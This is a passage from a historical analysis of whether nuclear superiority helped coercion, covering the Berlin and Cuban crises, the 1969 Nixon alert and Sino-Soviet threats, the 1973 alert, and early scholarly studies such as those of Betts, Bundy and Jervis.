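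Khrushchev seemed to have the missiles to back this up. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit with a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed him. During the 1960 campaign John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting a "missile gap" open in Moscow's favour. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) calls the accusation cynical, because the classified briefings Kennedy received as a candidate indicated that the United States was far ahead.

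The rocket that launched Sputnik made a poor weapon. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that the military version took twenty hours to prepare for launch and could not stay on alert for more than a day. Even in October 1962, only four of these missiles stood on regular military launch pads.

Khrushchev let his deadline pass in May 1959 in return for a conference of foreign ministers, and he dropped the ultimatum after visiting Eisenhower that September. He revived it when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, with a new deadline at the end of the year. He told Kennedy that if the United States wanted to start a war over Germany, "let it be so". The Soviet note-takers deliberately left the remark out of their transcript.

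The Western garrison in Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and Kennedy did not think NATO could credibly promise to defend it with conventional forces alone. The defence of Berlin therefore relied on a threat to use nuclear weapons first. On 15 July 1961 Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defence, warned the Soviet ambassador over lunch that nuclear war was a real possibility. He said it was not difficult to work out what would happen to Russia if 1,000, 7,000 or 20,000 megatons fell on it. The ambassador was about to go home for a month, so Soviet leaders presumably heard about the warning.

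Nitze and Dean Acheson wanted Kennedy to declare a national emergency, but he asked only for another $3.2 billion in defence spending from Congress. The American Prospect (1994) reports that military and intelligence leaders briefed him that July on plans for a pre-emptive attack, and that some of these leaders apparently expected a period of outright missile superiority.

On 13 August 1961, East Germany closed its border with West Berlin and began building the Wall. This stopped the flight of East Germans to the West, Khrushchev's most urgent problem in the city, without interfering with the Western troops or their access routes.

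### The disclosure of October 1961

On 21 October 1961 the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, told a business audience in Virginia that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. A month earlier, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which meant that the missile gap favoured the United States.

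Khrushchev told a party congress on 17 October that he would not insist on signing the German treaty by the end of the year. Gilpatric gave his speech four days later, so it cannot be credited with ending the Berlin crisis.

Khrushchev may still have retreated because of American strength. He had always known how few missiles he had, and Nitze's remarks in July suggested that the Americans were not intimidated. But the Wall is at least as good an explanation, because it had removed his main reason to hurry. Either way, his nuclear threats failed to get Western troops out of Berlin and won him talks at most.

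The speech probably mattered more for Khrushchev's decision in May 1962 to send medium-range missiles to Cuba. As long as the Americans overestimated his arsenal, he could get some political use out of missiles that did not exist, but after October 1961 he needed real ones. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but hundreds of medium-range ones that could reach it from Cuba.

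Khrushchev had other motives too. Norris mentions the American missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro, whose government the United States had tried to overthrow in the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961. But if the nuclear imbalance was one of Khrushchev's reasons, as seems likely, American superiority helped cause the crisis that its advocates regard as its greatest success.

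### The two arsenals in October 1962

The table gives Norris's counts. The American missile and bomber figures are for early November, when the alert was at its height.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear warheads | about 26,400 | about 3,300 |
| Weapons ready to use against the other's homeland | about 3,500 | about 300 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 182 | 42 |
| Submarine-launched missiles on alert | 112 | none in the crisis |
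| Strategic bombers | 1,479 | 160 |

The American bombers include medium-range aircraft that needed refuelling or overseas bases. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimate that the United States had more than 25,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,350, of which 300 to 500 were ready for use. Schwarz counts 36 Soviet intercontinental missiles, 392 warheads on bombers and 72 on submarines. Norris leaves the submarines out of his total because they would have had to come close to the American coast to fire, and none played a part in the crisis. On these estimates, the United States had roughly seven to twelve times as many usable weapons as the Soviet Union.

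Probably far fewer than 300 Soviet weapons would have reached the United States. All but about forty were bombs or missiles carried by aircraft that would have had to cross the Arctic and face American and Canadian fighters armed with nuclear missiles. Norris thinks these defences would probably have stopped every bomber, leaving only the 42 intercontinental missiles and whatever was ready in Cuba.

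The Soviet Union had 24 launchers in Cuba for missiles with a range of about 1,300 miles, enough to hit Washington or Dallas. These launchers would have increased the number of missiles it could fire at the United States at once by more than half. Only six to eight were operational by 28 October, but each could fire a missile with a one-megaton warhead. Norris estimates that one such explosion in or near a large city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

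Despite its enormous nuclear lead, the United States could not count on getting through a nuclear war without losing cities. As the comparison of critical risks showed, whether such a lead helps in a crisis depends on how leaders see the possible consequences.

### From the blockade to the settlement

The White House warned on 4 September 1962 that Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba would raise "the gravest issues". According to Commentary's *The Missiles of October* (1982), the Soviet news agency replied a week later that Moscow had no need to station nuclear weapons abroad. By then the first missiles had arrived in Cuba, and an American U-2 spy plane photographed their bases on 14 October.

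In a televised speech on 22 October, Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to keep out further offensive weapons. He also made a deterrent threat, promising "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a missile from Cuba. He backed the compellent demand for withdrawal mainly with the blockade and preparations for an invasion.

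On 24 October, as the blockade took effect, Strategic Air Command added a nuclear signal by going to DEFCON 2. Its commander, General Thomas Power, spoke to his forces without code, on his own initiative, so that the Soviets would hear how ready the command was. It was already launching 66 B-52s a day on airborne alert, each with at least 4.4 megatons of bombs, and had scattered 183 shorter-range bombers across 32 airfields.

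The two sides did not confront each other at sea that day, although Secretary of State Dean Rusk supposedly said that they were eyeball to eyeball and "the other fellow just blinked". Norris cites research by Michael Dobbs showing that Khrushchev had ordered some of his ships to turn back on 23 October, and that they were more than 500 nautical miles away by the time of Rusk's remark. Khrushchev's first retreat therefore came before the DEFCON 2 alert but after Kennedy's speech.

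On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy suggesting that he could withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly asked the United States to also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That same day Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy warned that if the Soviet Union did not remove the bases, the United States would. He also assured Dobrynin that the United States would not invade Cuba, and that the missiles would leave Turkey after the crisis as long as Moscow did not treat their removal as part of a deal. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November, while the two governments settled the removal of 42 Soviet bombers from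 Cuba. The United States took down the last Jupiter missile in Turkey the following April.

### Whether superiority made Kennedy bolder

For years most Americans thought that Khrushchev had simply backed down. The National Security Archive (2024) quotes Kennedy's biographer Arthur Schlesinger praising the president's "matchlessly calibrated" handling of the crisis. Kennedy encouraged this view by hiding the assurance about Turkey, even from his vice president. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) argues that he sacrificed both the truth and his ambassador to the United Nations.

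Participants and scholars have offered five main explanations for the outcome: American nuclear superiority, American conventional superiority around Cuba, higher American stakes, fear of war on both sides, and a trade. Most concede that more than one contributed.

Nitze was among those who put the most weight on superiority. He sat on the ExComm, Kennedy's committee of advisers for the crisis, and wanted harsher action against Cuba. He did not want a war, and he expected the Soviets to give way because the Americans were stronger in both nuclear and conventional forces. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, agreed about the nuclear advantage and later said that American preponderance was "what made the Russians back off".

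Kennedy secretly recorded the ExComm's meetings, and on the tapes he does not seem to have shared Nitze's view of nuclear superiority. On 16 October he asked what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". Prologue Magazine notes that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, also thought that the missiles did not alter the strategic balance at all, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (2012) points out that the administration publicly implied that the missiles did alter the balance. Kennedy later told McNamara that the weapons in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me".

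Six of his advisers made the same case in public twenty years later. One was Gilpatric, who had announced the American lead in 1961. In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Rusk, McNamara and colleagues (1982) wrote that nuclear superiority was not a critical factor, because a nuclear war would already have been a catastrophe for both sides. They added, "No one of us ever reviewed the nuclear balance for comfort." They thought the decisive military element was conventional superiority in the Caribbean, where the United States could impose a blockade and, if necessary, invade.

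Their statement has the usual weaknesses of memory, and some of its signatories were advocating a change in nuclear policy. Earlier in 1982, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had publicly urged NATO to consider renouncing the first use of nuclear weapons. But the statement agrees with what Kennedy said on the tapes, before anyone was arguing about the lessons of the crisis.

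Preble and Ruiz (2026) go further in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center paper. They read the recordings as showing that, at the moment of greatest danger, the president found the larger American arsenal irrelevant and felt trapped by it because it narrowed his choices. They object that Matthew Kroenig relies on men such as Dillon and General Curtis LeMay, who did not have to make the decision. They quote the historian Campbell Craig, who says that in the last days of the crisis the larger arsenal "mattered nothing to JFK".

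They are convincing about Kennedy's fear. But the "trap" is their own interpretation, and none of the remarks they quote goes that far. They also get two details wrong. They contrast the missiles in Cuba with some 3,350 warheads in the Soviet strategic arsenal, but that figure is for the whole stockpile, most of which could not reach the United States. And they say Rusk did not know about the missile trade, although he signed the 1982 statement as one of those "privy to that decision".

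Kennedy also took considerable risks when he blockaded an ally of a nuclear power, allowed a worldwide alert and prepared an invasion. A president who dreads nuclear war can still draw some confidence from knowing that his opponent has even more to fear from it. The recordings contain little sign that Kennedy felt this confidence, but they don't rule it out.

*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces how key members of the ExComm reached their positions and finds that the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons was a crucial influence on their recommendations. The small Soviet arsenal therefore restrained the United States, whether or not American superiority also encouraged it.

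### Whether inferiority made Khrushchev retreat

Whether the threat worked depends more on Khrushchev's state of mind than on Kennedy's. In *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985), an early study of the newly released American documents, Marc Trachtenberg concluded that the strategic balance did matter in 1962 but may have affected the two sides differently. The Americans may have taken little comfort from being ahead while the Soviets worried a great deal about being behind. He also warned that historical work on the crisis was still at an early stage and that his conclusion had little bearing on basic questions of policy.

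This possibility weakens much of the case against superiority, including Preble and Ruiz's, because Kennedy's words are poor evidence of what frightened Khrushchev. No Soviet tapes comparable to Kennedy's have come to light. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said decades later that Khrushchev and his military advisers knew they were behind by about 17 to 1. Norris thinks the true ratio was closer to 12 to 1, but an exaggerated figure would have worried them more. Nye (2012) writes that such a lead makes the outcome look predictable "at first glance".

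Khrushchev's letter of 26 October is better evidence, since he wrote it during the crisis. He told Kennedy that if war broke out, "it would not be in our power to contain or stop it". He was expressing a fear of war in general and did not mention the size of anyone's arsenal. But he would hardly have pointed out his own weakness to his opponent, so his silence proves little. In the version of his article printed in The Moscow Times (2012), Nye argues that the ratio of weapons mattered less than the fear of what even a few would do.

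Both leaders had good reason to fear losing control. On 27 October an American plane collecting air samples strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia. The same day, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to Preble and Ruiz, its commander thought war had started and ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard and refused to consent.

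Brinkmanship theory requires this kind of danger, and the danger was real. But Kennedy and Khrushchev did not know about the torpedo, so it cannot have influenced their bargaining. They could only fear that something like it might happen. According to Craig, this fear led both men in the final days to offer more than the other was demanding. The fear better explains why they hurried to settle than why they settled on those terms.

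### Local forces

The six advisers attributed the outcome to American conventional superiority near Cuba. That superiority explains why Khrushchev could not break the blockade, but it less clearly explains why he decided to remove the missiles. The Americans did not know that he had nearly 42,000 troops on the island, four times their estimate, and 158 nuclear warheads. About a hundred of these were for cruise missiles, short-range rockets and bombers that could have attacked an invasion force.

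Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander ever had authority to use these weapons without asking Moscow. Norris reports testimony that he had it until Khrushchev withdrew it after Kennedy's speech, and documents indicating that he always needed permission. Either way, no lock or code would have stopped the crews from firing the weapons. The United States could probably have taken Cuba with conventional forces only if the Soviets had accepted defeat without using them.

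Khrushchev knew all this, so it is difficult to separate the effect of local superiority from that of fear of nuclear war. He faced an invasion that he could have resisted only by starting a nuclear war. The tougher action that Nitze favoured also risked nuclear war. His biographer concludes that it would have led the Soviets to use nuclear weapons against American troops.

Berlin makes the explanation look even weaker. The Soviet Union had the stronger local forces there but failed to dislodge the Western garrison in either 1958 or 1961. American officials had long expected Khrushchev to answer an attack on Cuba by moving against West Berlin, and he could have answered the blockade the same way, but he did not. Something other than the balance of local forces held him back, and either nuclear inferiority or a general fear of war could explain his restraint.

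Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, wrote in 2018 that it is still hard to be sure whether America's nuclear or conventional advantage was more decisive in Cuba. His caution seems justified, because the United States had both.

### Stakes

Perhaps the Americans simply cared more about the outcome than the Soviets did. Cuba is ninety miles from Florida, and Kennedy had publicly warned against missiles there. On 22 October he told the country that the United States could not accept the deployment "if our courage and our commitments are ever to be trusted" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, 1982).

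Kennedy was less sure of this in private. On the tape of 16 October, he says he should have declared in September that he did not care about missiles in Cuba. But since he had promised not to allow them, he thought doing nothing would invite greater risks later. His promise had therefore created much of the American stake. Khrushchev had less to lose by yielding, because he could give up the missiles and still keep Cuba as an ally.

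The same reasoning fits Berlin, where the Western powers were defending a position they already held. But scholars tend to judge the stakes after they know who gave way. In the Cuban crisis, Khrushchev also had a reputation to lose, and he had promised to protect Castro. If Kennedy had backed down instead, scholars could easily have explained why Moscow cared more.

### The trade

On 27 October Kennedy told the ExComm that exchanging the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba would look like a very fair trade to "any other rational man". Bundy objected that the allies would lose faith in American protection if the United States appeared to trade Turkey's defence for its own. Kennedy avoided the appearance of a trade by secretly assuring the Soviets that the missiles in Turkey would be removed.

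The 1982 statement says this was not a deal, because Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the assurance would lapse if Moscow treated it as one. The distinction protected the administration at home and in NATO, but each government did what the other had asked. Rusk and his colleagues themselves say that both assurances made it easier for Moscow to withdraw.

The United States gave up little military capability by removing the Jupiters from Turkey. There were only fifteen, all obsolete, and submarines with Polaris missiles took over their role. According to the statement, Kennedy had wanted them out since 1961. But Norris quotes a scholar who finds that Kennedy never ordered their removal before the crisis, because he thought it riskier than leaving them in place. Khrushchev did get the missiles removed sooner than he otherwise would have.

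Khrushchev may not have needed the American promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. His letter of 26 October had asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba, so he might have settled for that. If so, American pressure deserves more of the credit for the Soviet withdrawal. But Kennedy could not rely on this, because by 27 October Khrushchev had publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters as well and would have had to drop that demand.

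### Who won, and what the threat can claim

On the first of the five tests, the demand was very clear, but the nuclear threat behind it was mostly implicit. Kennedy promised nuclear retaliation only if someone fired a missile from Cuba, and his brother warned of an attack on the bases. The alert was nuclear, but Power did not say in his message what the Soviets had to do to end it.

Moscow received the demand directly and must have noticed the alert, so the crisis passes the second test. The third is harder to meet, since none of the Soviet documents that Norris or Preble and Ruiz quote shows that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles because the American arsenal was larger. In a handwritten note on a letter to Castro, he claimed success, saying that "we wrung a statement from America" that it would not invade. He was writing to an ally furious about the withdrawal, so the note does not prove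 his motives either.

On the fourth test, the other explanations are too strong to dismiss, and on the fifth, the United States clearly gave something in return. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that the danger of nuclear war pushed Khrushchev to withdraw. The larger American arsenal may have made that danger seem worse to Soviet leaders, but nobody has shown how much.

Who won also depends on where the story starts. Kennedy called the missiles an unjustified change in the status quo, which made Khrushchev the challenger and the United States the defender. By Sechser's rule the American demand was still compellent, because the missiles were already in Cuba. But this compellence was unusually easy, since the Americans wanted only to restore the situation of a few months earlier. An essay also called *The Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the immediate outcome in these terms, with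 no Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba and no American invasion.

Castro could date the Cuban missile crisis from the Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. The United States kept trying to weaken his government after the invasion failed, and Admiral Arleigh Burke noted after a White House meeting that May that the United States would probably have to intervene sooner or later. From this point of view, the United States was the challenger and the Soviet missiles were meant to deter it.

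| | Leaving out the American assurances | Counting the American assurances |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union as challenger** | A clear American victory: the missiles left | An American victory at a price: the missiles left, but so did those in Turkey |
| **United States as challenger** | A mixed result: the missiles left, but Castro stayed | Largely a Soviet success: Castro stayed, with a promise of no invasion, and the missiles left Turkey |

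Most early accounts belong in the top left corner because their writers did not know about the agreement to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Krepon is close to the top right because he calls the outcome a win for Washington, conditional on removing the Jupiters and leaving Castro in power. Khrushchev's note puts him at the bottom right. Downes and Glaser credit both sides with some success, but researchers who have to record the crisis as a single win or loss cannot do that.

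The bottom right entry is the hardest to defend in full. Rusk and his colleagues say that Kennedy preferred not to invade anyway, in which case he gave up little by promising not to. Khrushchev could not be sure of that, so ending the threat of invasion had some value for him. But he had to take his missiles home in public and keep quiet about the American ones in Turkey, so most of the world thought he had lost. *Time*, which published the advisers' statement, suggested that the humiliation may have hastened his fall from power in 1964 and encouraged the Soviet military build-up that followed.

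## Alerts, threats and the first systematic studies, 1969 to 1990

The clear American lead of October 1962 lasted only a few more years. Over the next decade the Soviet Union built well over a thousand intercontinental missiles, most of them in underground silos, and sent missile submarines to patrol within range of American cities. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an agreement that froze land-based launchers at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Americans still had more warheads, because they were fitting several to each missile, but neither side could strike first and escape a devastating reply. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, describes rough numerical parity by the late 1960s, with forces on both sides that could survive a first strike.

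The United States put its nuclear forces on alert in October 1969 and again in October 1973. Yet if nuclear superiority was the reason it had won the earlier crises, it should by then have had little to gain from nuclear threats against Moscow. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, had nuclear forces far superior to China's and tried to exploit that advantage.

### Nixon's secret alert

Nixon took office in January 1969 and wanted to negotiate an end to the Vietnam War. That summer he wrote privately to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, threatening "measures of great consequence and force" unless there was a serious breakthrough by 1 November. Ho rebuffed him. Nixon then turned to the Soviet Union, North Vietnam's main arms supplier, hoping that its leaders would press Hanoi to settle if they thought he might do something reckless. Seeming reckless was the last of Ellsberg's four ways to make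 a threat credible, and people later called Nixon's use of it his "madman" strategy.

From 13 to 30 October the United States stopped combat training flights, put more strategic bombers on alert and flew nuclear-armed B-52s in circles over the polar ice cap. Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice all this without the American public finding out. Downes and Glaser think the need for secrecy kept the alert so limited that it looked like a bluff.

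Soviet leaders also had to guess what the alert was for. Kennedy had announced his demand before the alert of 1962, but in 1969 nobody told them that the bombers were connected to Vietnam. They had good reason to think of China instead, since they had spent the summer hinting at a nuclear strike there and were about to open border talks in Beijing. The alert could have been a warning to leave China alone. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, apparently never considered this.

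The deadline passed without a settlement, and Nixon did not carry out the measures he had threatened. The alert failed, but it is poor evidence about nuclear compellence in general because the Soviet Union could hardly comply with a demand it had not understood.

### The Soviet campaign against China

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited and often submerged island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty of them. China had been a nuclear power for less than five years, and the CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. The Soviet Union had already moved missiles with 500-kiloton warheads to the border and roughly doubled the number of its divisions there since 1965.

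Soviet superiority therefore failed to deter the attack. Gerson finds that the nuclear balance played no apparent part in Mao's decision. Mao wanted to teach Moscow a lesson and then stop, and he reportedly ordered an end to the fighting after a much larger battle on 15 March. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression by an increasingly unpredictable neighbour.

Soviet leaders wanted China to resume the border negotiations that had collapsed in 1964. On 21 March Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. China sent no substantive answer to formal proposals on 29 March and 11 April. In May it agreed in principle to negotiate if Moscow first admitted that the nineteenth-century border treaties were unequal. According to the National Security Archive, Moscow refused, and in the meantime Beijing would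 take part only in low-level talks about river navigation.

The Soviet Union combined its proposals with nuclear threats that its leaders never made in person. In March, radio broadcasts in Mandarin described the range of Soviet rockets as practically unlimited and reminded listeners that China had no nuclear missiles to match them. Moscow denied making any threats when foreign reporters asked. Zhou Enlai told Mao on 3 April that the Soviets were putting on "an empty show of strength". In June, Soviet bombers moved east and practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. China still did not give way. In July, four marshals whom Mao had asked to assess the danger reported that a major Soviet attack was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

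The pressure became much more serious in August. On the 13th, Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters ambushed a Chinese force in Xinjiang, in far western China. Gerson puts the Chinese dead at 38, while Preble and Ruiz put them at 28. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman, a State Department official, over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov suggested that a strike would remove the Chinese nuclear threat "for decades" and weaken Mao at home. Stearman replied that the United States would want to keep out of it. Moscow put similar questions to communist parties in Australia, Finland and Italy.

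| Date in 1969 | Soviet and American moves | Chinese moves |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 August | The CIA director, Richard Helms, tells reporters that Moscow has been asking East European governments about a strike | Beijing plans evacuations, orders people to dig shelters and mobilises the border provinces |
| 6–11 September | Kosygin, in Hanoi for Ho Chi Minh's funeral, proposes a meeting | Mao deliberates for several days and agrees, and Zhou meets Kosygin at Beijing airport |
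| 16 September | Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, writes in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear forces are aimed at Chinese nuclear sites | China steps up war preparations and tests nuclear devices on 23 and 29 September |
| 26 September | Kosygin proposes formal border talks in Beijing | On 7 October China publicly agrees to talks without the admission about unequal treaties |
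| Mid-October | A Soviet delegation prepares to fly to Beijing | Mao and other leaders leave the capital, and China puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 20 October | Talks begin | Talks begin |

At the airport Zhou immediately asked Kosygin about the rumours of a strike. Zhou played down China's arsenal, saying the Soviets must know how little it could do, but warned that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and "fight to the bitter end". China was using the threat of an endless conventional war to deter a nuclear attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the idea of an invasion by millions of Chinese made the Politburo almost frantic.

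### How much the threats achieved

Gerson calls the crisis a rare success for nuclear compellence. Downes and Glaser treat the practice attacks of June as a failed threat and the enquiries of August as a separate, successful one. The August enquiries are one of only three plausible successes among the ten nuclear threats on their list.

Moscow had stated its demand clearly in several formal notes, but the nuclear threat was harder to interpret. Davydov described the destruction of China's arsenal without asking about border talks, and Moscow might have wanted that arsenal destroyed whether or not China negotiated. Andrei Grechko, the Soviet defence minister, reportedly favoured a massive nuclear attack, but Gerson finds no evidence that the leadership seriously contemplated one. A 1971 American intelligence estimate concluded that the hints were mainly meant to move China into negotiations.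 The Russian historian Viktor Gobarev, whom Downes and Glaser quote, agrees.

Chinese leaders were certainly frightened. In October Mao said that it was dangerous to keep the whole leadership in Beijing, because one atomic bomb would kill many of them. It is less certain that this fear made them negotiate. Gerson emphasizes Helms's briefing most and says that China ordered war preparations as soon as it learned of it. The dates make this doubtful. Beijing's first order is dated 27 August, the same day as the briefing, but Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington and American newspapers ran the story on the 28th. A Chinese statement in June had also mentioned a press report of Soviet soundings, so the idea was not new. The ambush in Xinjiang, a conventional attack, had surprised Mao two weeks earlier and is at least as likely to have caused the alarm.

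The order of later events also fits poorly with a simple story of coercion, because Chinese leaders became more afraid after they agreed to talk. They worried that Kosygin's aircraft might bring commandos, and afterwards that his visit had been a smokescreen for a surprise attack. In October they feared that the delegation's plane might be carrying nuclear weapons. If talks could provide cover for an attack, agreeing to them was not an obvious way to avoid one, though Mao may still have thought that refusing was more dangerous.

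Several other factors may explain China's decision. On 22 March, before most of the threats, Mao had told Zhou to prepare for negotiations. An article from the Hoover Institution emphasises Ho's death, which gave the two governments an opportunity to start winding down the conflict. Ho's death helps explain how the meeting came about, but it is less clear why Mao accepted it after turning down Soviet offers for months. The political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho points to a message, passed on by Romanian diplomats, that Nixon wanted normal relations with China. He argues that it supported some Chinese officials' view that talks with Moscow would help bring Washington closer. Downes and Glaser object that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians do not mention Nixon's message. But their own explanation also relies mostly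 on the sequence of events and the evidence of Chinese fear.

There is a good case that the nuclear threats contributed, probably together with the fighting. No other episode in the record offers such strong evidence that a nuclear-armed target feared an attack while deciding whether to comply. But the demand was very small. China dropped its insistence on an admission about old treaties and began talks. It then stonewalled, Moscow made most of the later concessions, and a final settlement took decades. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore call the Soviet success, if it was one, "feeble". Downes and Glaser reply that Moscow had demanded only talks and made no nuclear threats over the border itself. That is a fair way to judge the threat, but success by that standard tells us little about whether a superior power could make a weaker one give up something valuable.

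The crisis gives only qualified support to the idea that the side with the larger arsenal wins. The Soviet Union was as far ahead in March, when China attacked, and in June, when China ignored the bombers, as it was in September. But by September the Chinese had become much more willing to believe that Moscow might strike. Downes and Glaser conclude that Moscow's signals mattered more than the nuclear balance. The balance was probably still necessary, because Moscow could plausibly talk of destroying China's nuclear forces only while they were small and easy to find.

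Preble and Ruiz instead emphasise Chinese defiance, citing Zhou's remark to a Pakistani visitor that China would answer a pre-emptive attack with a war that would "know no boundaries". But Kissinger heard about this remark in early August, before the ambush in Xinjiang and Davydov's lunch, so it cannot show how Zhou reacted to either.

The threats also created a danger that Moscow probably did not want. On 18 October Lin Biao, China's defence minister, ordered the missile forces to prepare for launch. He had not first obtained Mao's approval, and his order included a type of missile that was not yet operational. This is the only time China is known to have put its nuclear weapons on combat alert. Gerson points out that Soviet intelligence could have mistaken the preparations for an imminent attack, which might have led Moscow to strike first.

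### The alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October, Israeli forces had encircled Egypt's Third Army, and President Anwar Sadat asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops to enforce a ceasefire. Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that if the Americans would not take part, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. That night the United States put its forces around the world on DEFCON 3, one level below the alert Strategic Air Command had reached in 1962.

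The alert was a deterrent threat, meant to keep the Soviet Union from sending troops, which it had not yet done. Downes and Glaser distinguish the alert from a note that Washington sent to Sadat the same day. Washington told him that it could not agree to his request, and asked him to consider what would happen to Egypt if "the two great nuclear countries" confronted each other there. Sadat could reasonably take this as a demand to withdraw his invitation, which would make it compellence.

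It was a very weak example. The note did not tell Sadat to do anything, and a nuclear war would have required several further decisions by other governments. Sadat did drop the request, but he had better reasons. He needed to stop the fighting and save the Third Army, and the Americans were asking him to give up only one way of doing that. On 25 October the UN Security Council voted to send a peacekeeping force that excluded troops from the great powers. According to a second-hand account by the Soviet official Victor Israelyan, Sadat dismissed the American alert as "cheap blackmail".

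The deterrent threat more plausibly succeeded, since Soviet troops stayed out. But Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that Brezhnev had not intended to send them, in which case there was nothing to deter. Even if the alert did make Moscow more cautious, American superiority cannot explain it, because by 1973 the United States no longer had a meaningful advantage. The alert might have worked by showing how strongly Washington opposed Soviet intervention, which Peter Rodman, one of Kissinger's aides, later said the Americans considered "absolutely impermissible".

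### The first comparisons

In *Force Without War* (1978), Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan listed 215 occasions between 1946 and 1975 on which the United States had used its armed forces to influence other governments without going to war. In the 33 cases they studied in detail, American aims had often been met after six months, but these successes often had not lasted when checked again after three years. Displays of force worked better at getting a government to continue what it was doing than at getting it to change, as one would expect if compellence is harder than deterrence.

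Strategic nuclear forces took part in nineteen of the 215 incidents. Blechman and Kaplan found no evidence that the Soviet-American nuclear balance influenced the results. This finding was important because the balance changed greatly over the period, from American monopoly to parity. But nineteen is a small number, and the incidents had little in common. One was a flight of American bombers to Uruguay in 1947 for a presidential inauguration, which was not nuclear blackmail. The list omits the alert of October 1969, which was still secret, and the Soviet threats over Suez and against China, because it covers only American actions.

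Richard Betts's *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) examines in depth about a dozen crises, from the Berlin blockade to 1980, and what leaders thought about the two arsenals when they made or faced a threat. Betts compared two explanations of who prevails. If the balance of power decides crises, the side with the nuclear advantage should be bolder and should usually prevail. The alternative is that the balance of interests decides them, so the side with more at stake, normally the one defending the status quo, should prevail.

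Betts found that neither explanation fitted all the cases. American presidents made nuclear threats in the 1950s even though they doubted that the United States could get through a nuclear war without terrible losses. Their successors still made such threats under parity, in 1973 and in 1980, when officials in Jimmy Carter's administration hinted at using nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet advance towards the Persian Gulf. Presidents seldom worked out in advance what they would do if a threat failed. The balance of interests was not a much better guide, because each government could usually believe that it was defending something vital. Betts still thought the threats might have helped, since even a small chance of nuclear war could make an opponent careful, although nobody could say how much it had contributed.

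McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former adviser, judged nuclear threats more harshly in his 1984 essay, "The Unimpressive Record of Atomic Diplomacy". He thought that Americans had credited these threats with successes that the evidence did not support, including Truman's supposed ultimatum over Iran, and that Soviet threats had worked no better. He believed nuclear weapons mainly made everyone cautious, and he called this existential deterrence because it came from the existence of weapons that might be used and depended little on how many each side had. Bundy was not neutral, because he had campaigned against first use, but records released since then have mostly supported him on the early cases.

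### Jervis, Nitze and the meaning of superiority

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, explained why the record might look like this. He made the argument in a 1979 article, "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter", and developed it in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a stronger army protected its own population and threatened the other side's. Once both sides have a secure second strike, the side that is losing can still destroy the side that is winning, and extra warheads do not prevent this.

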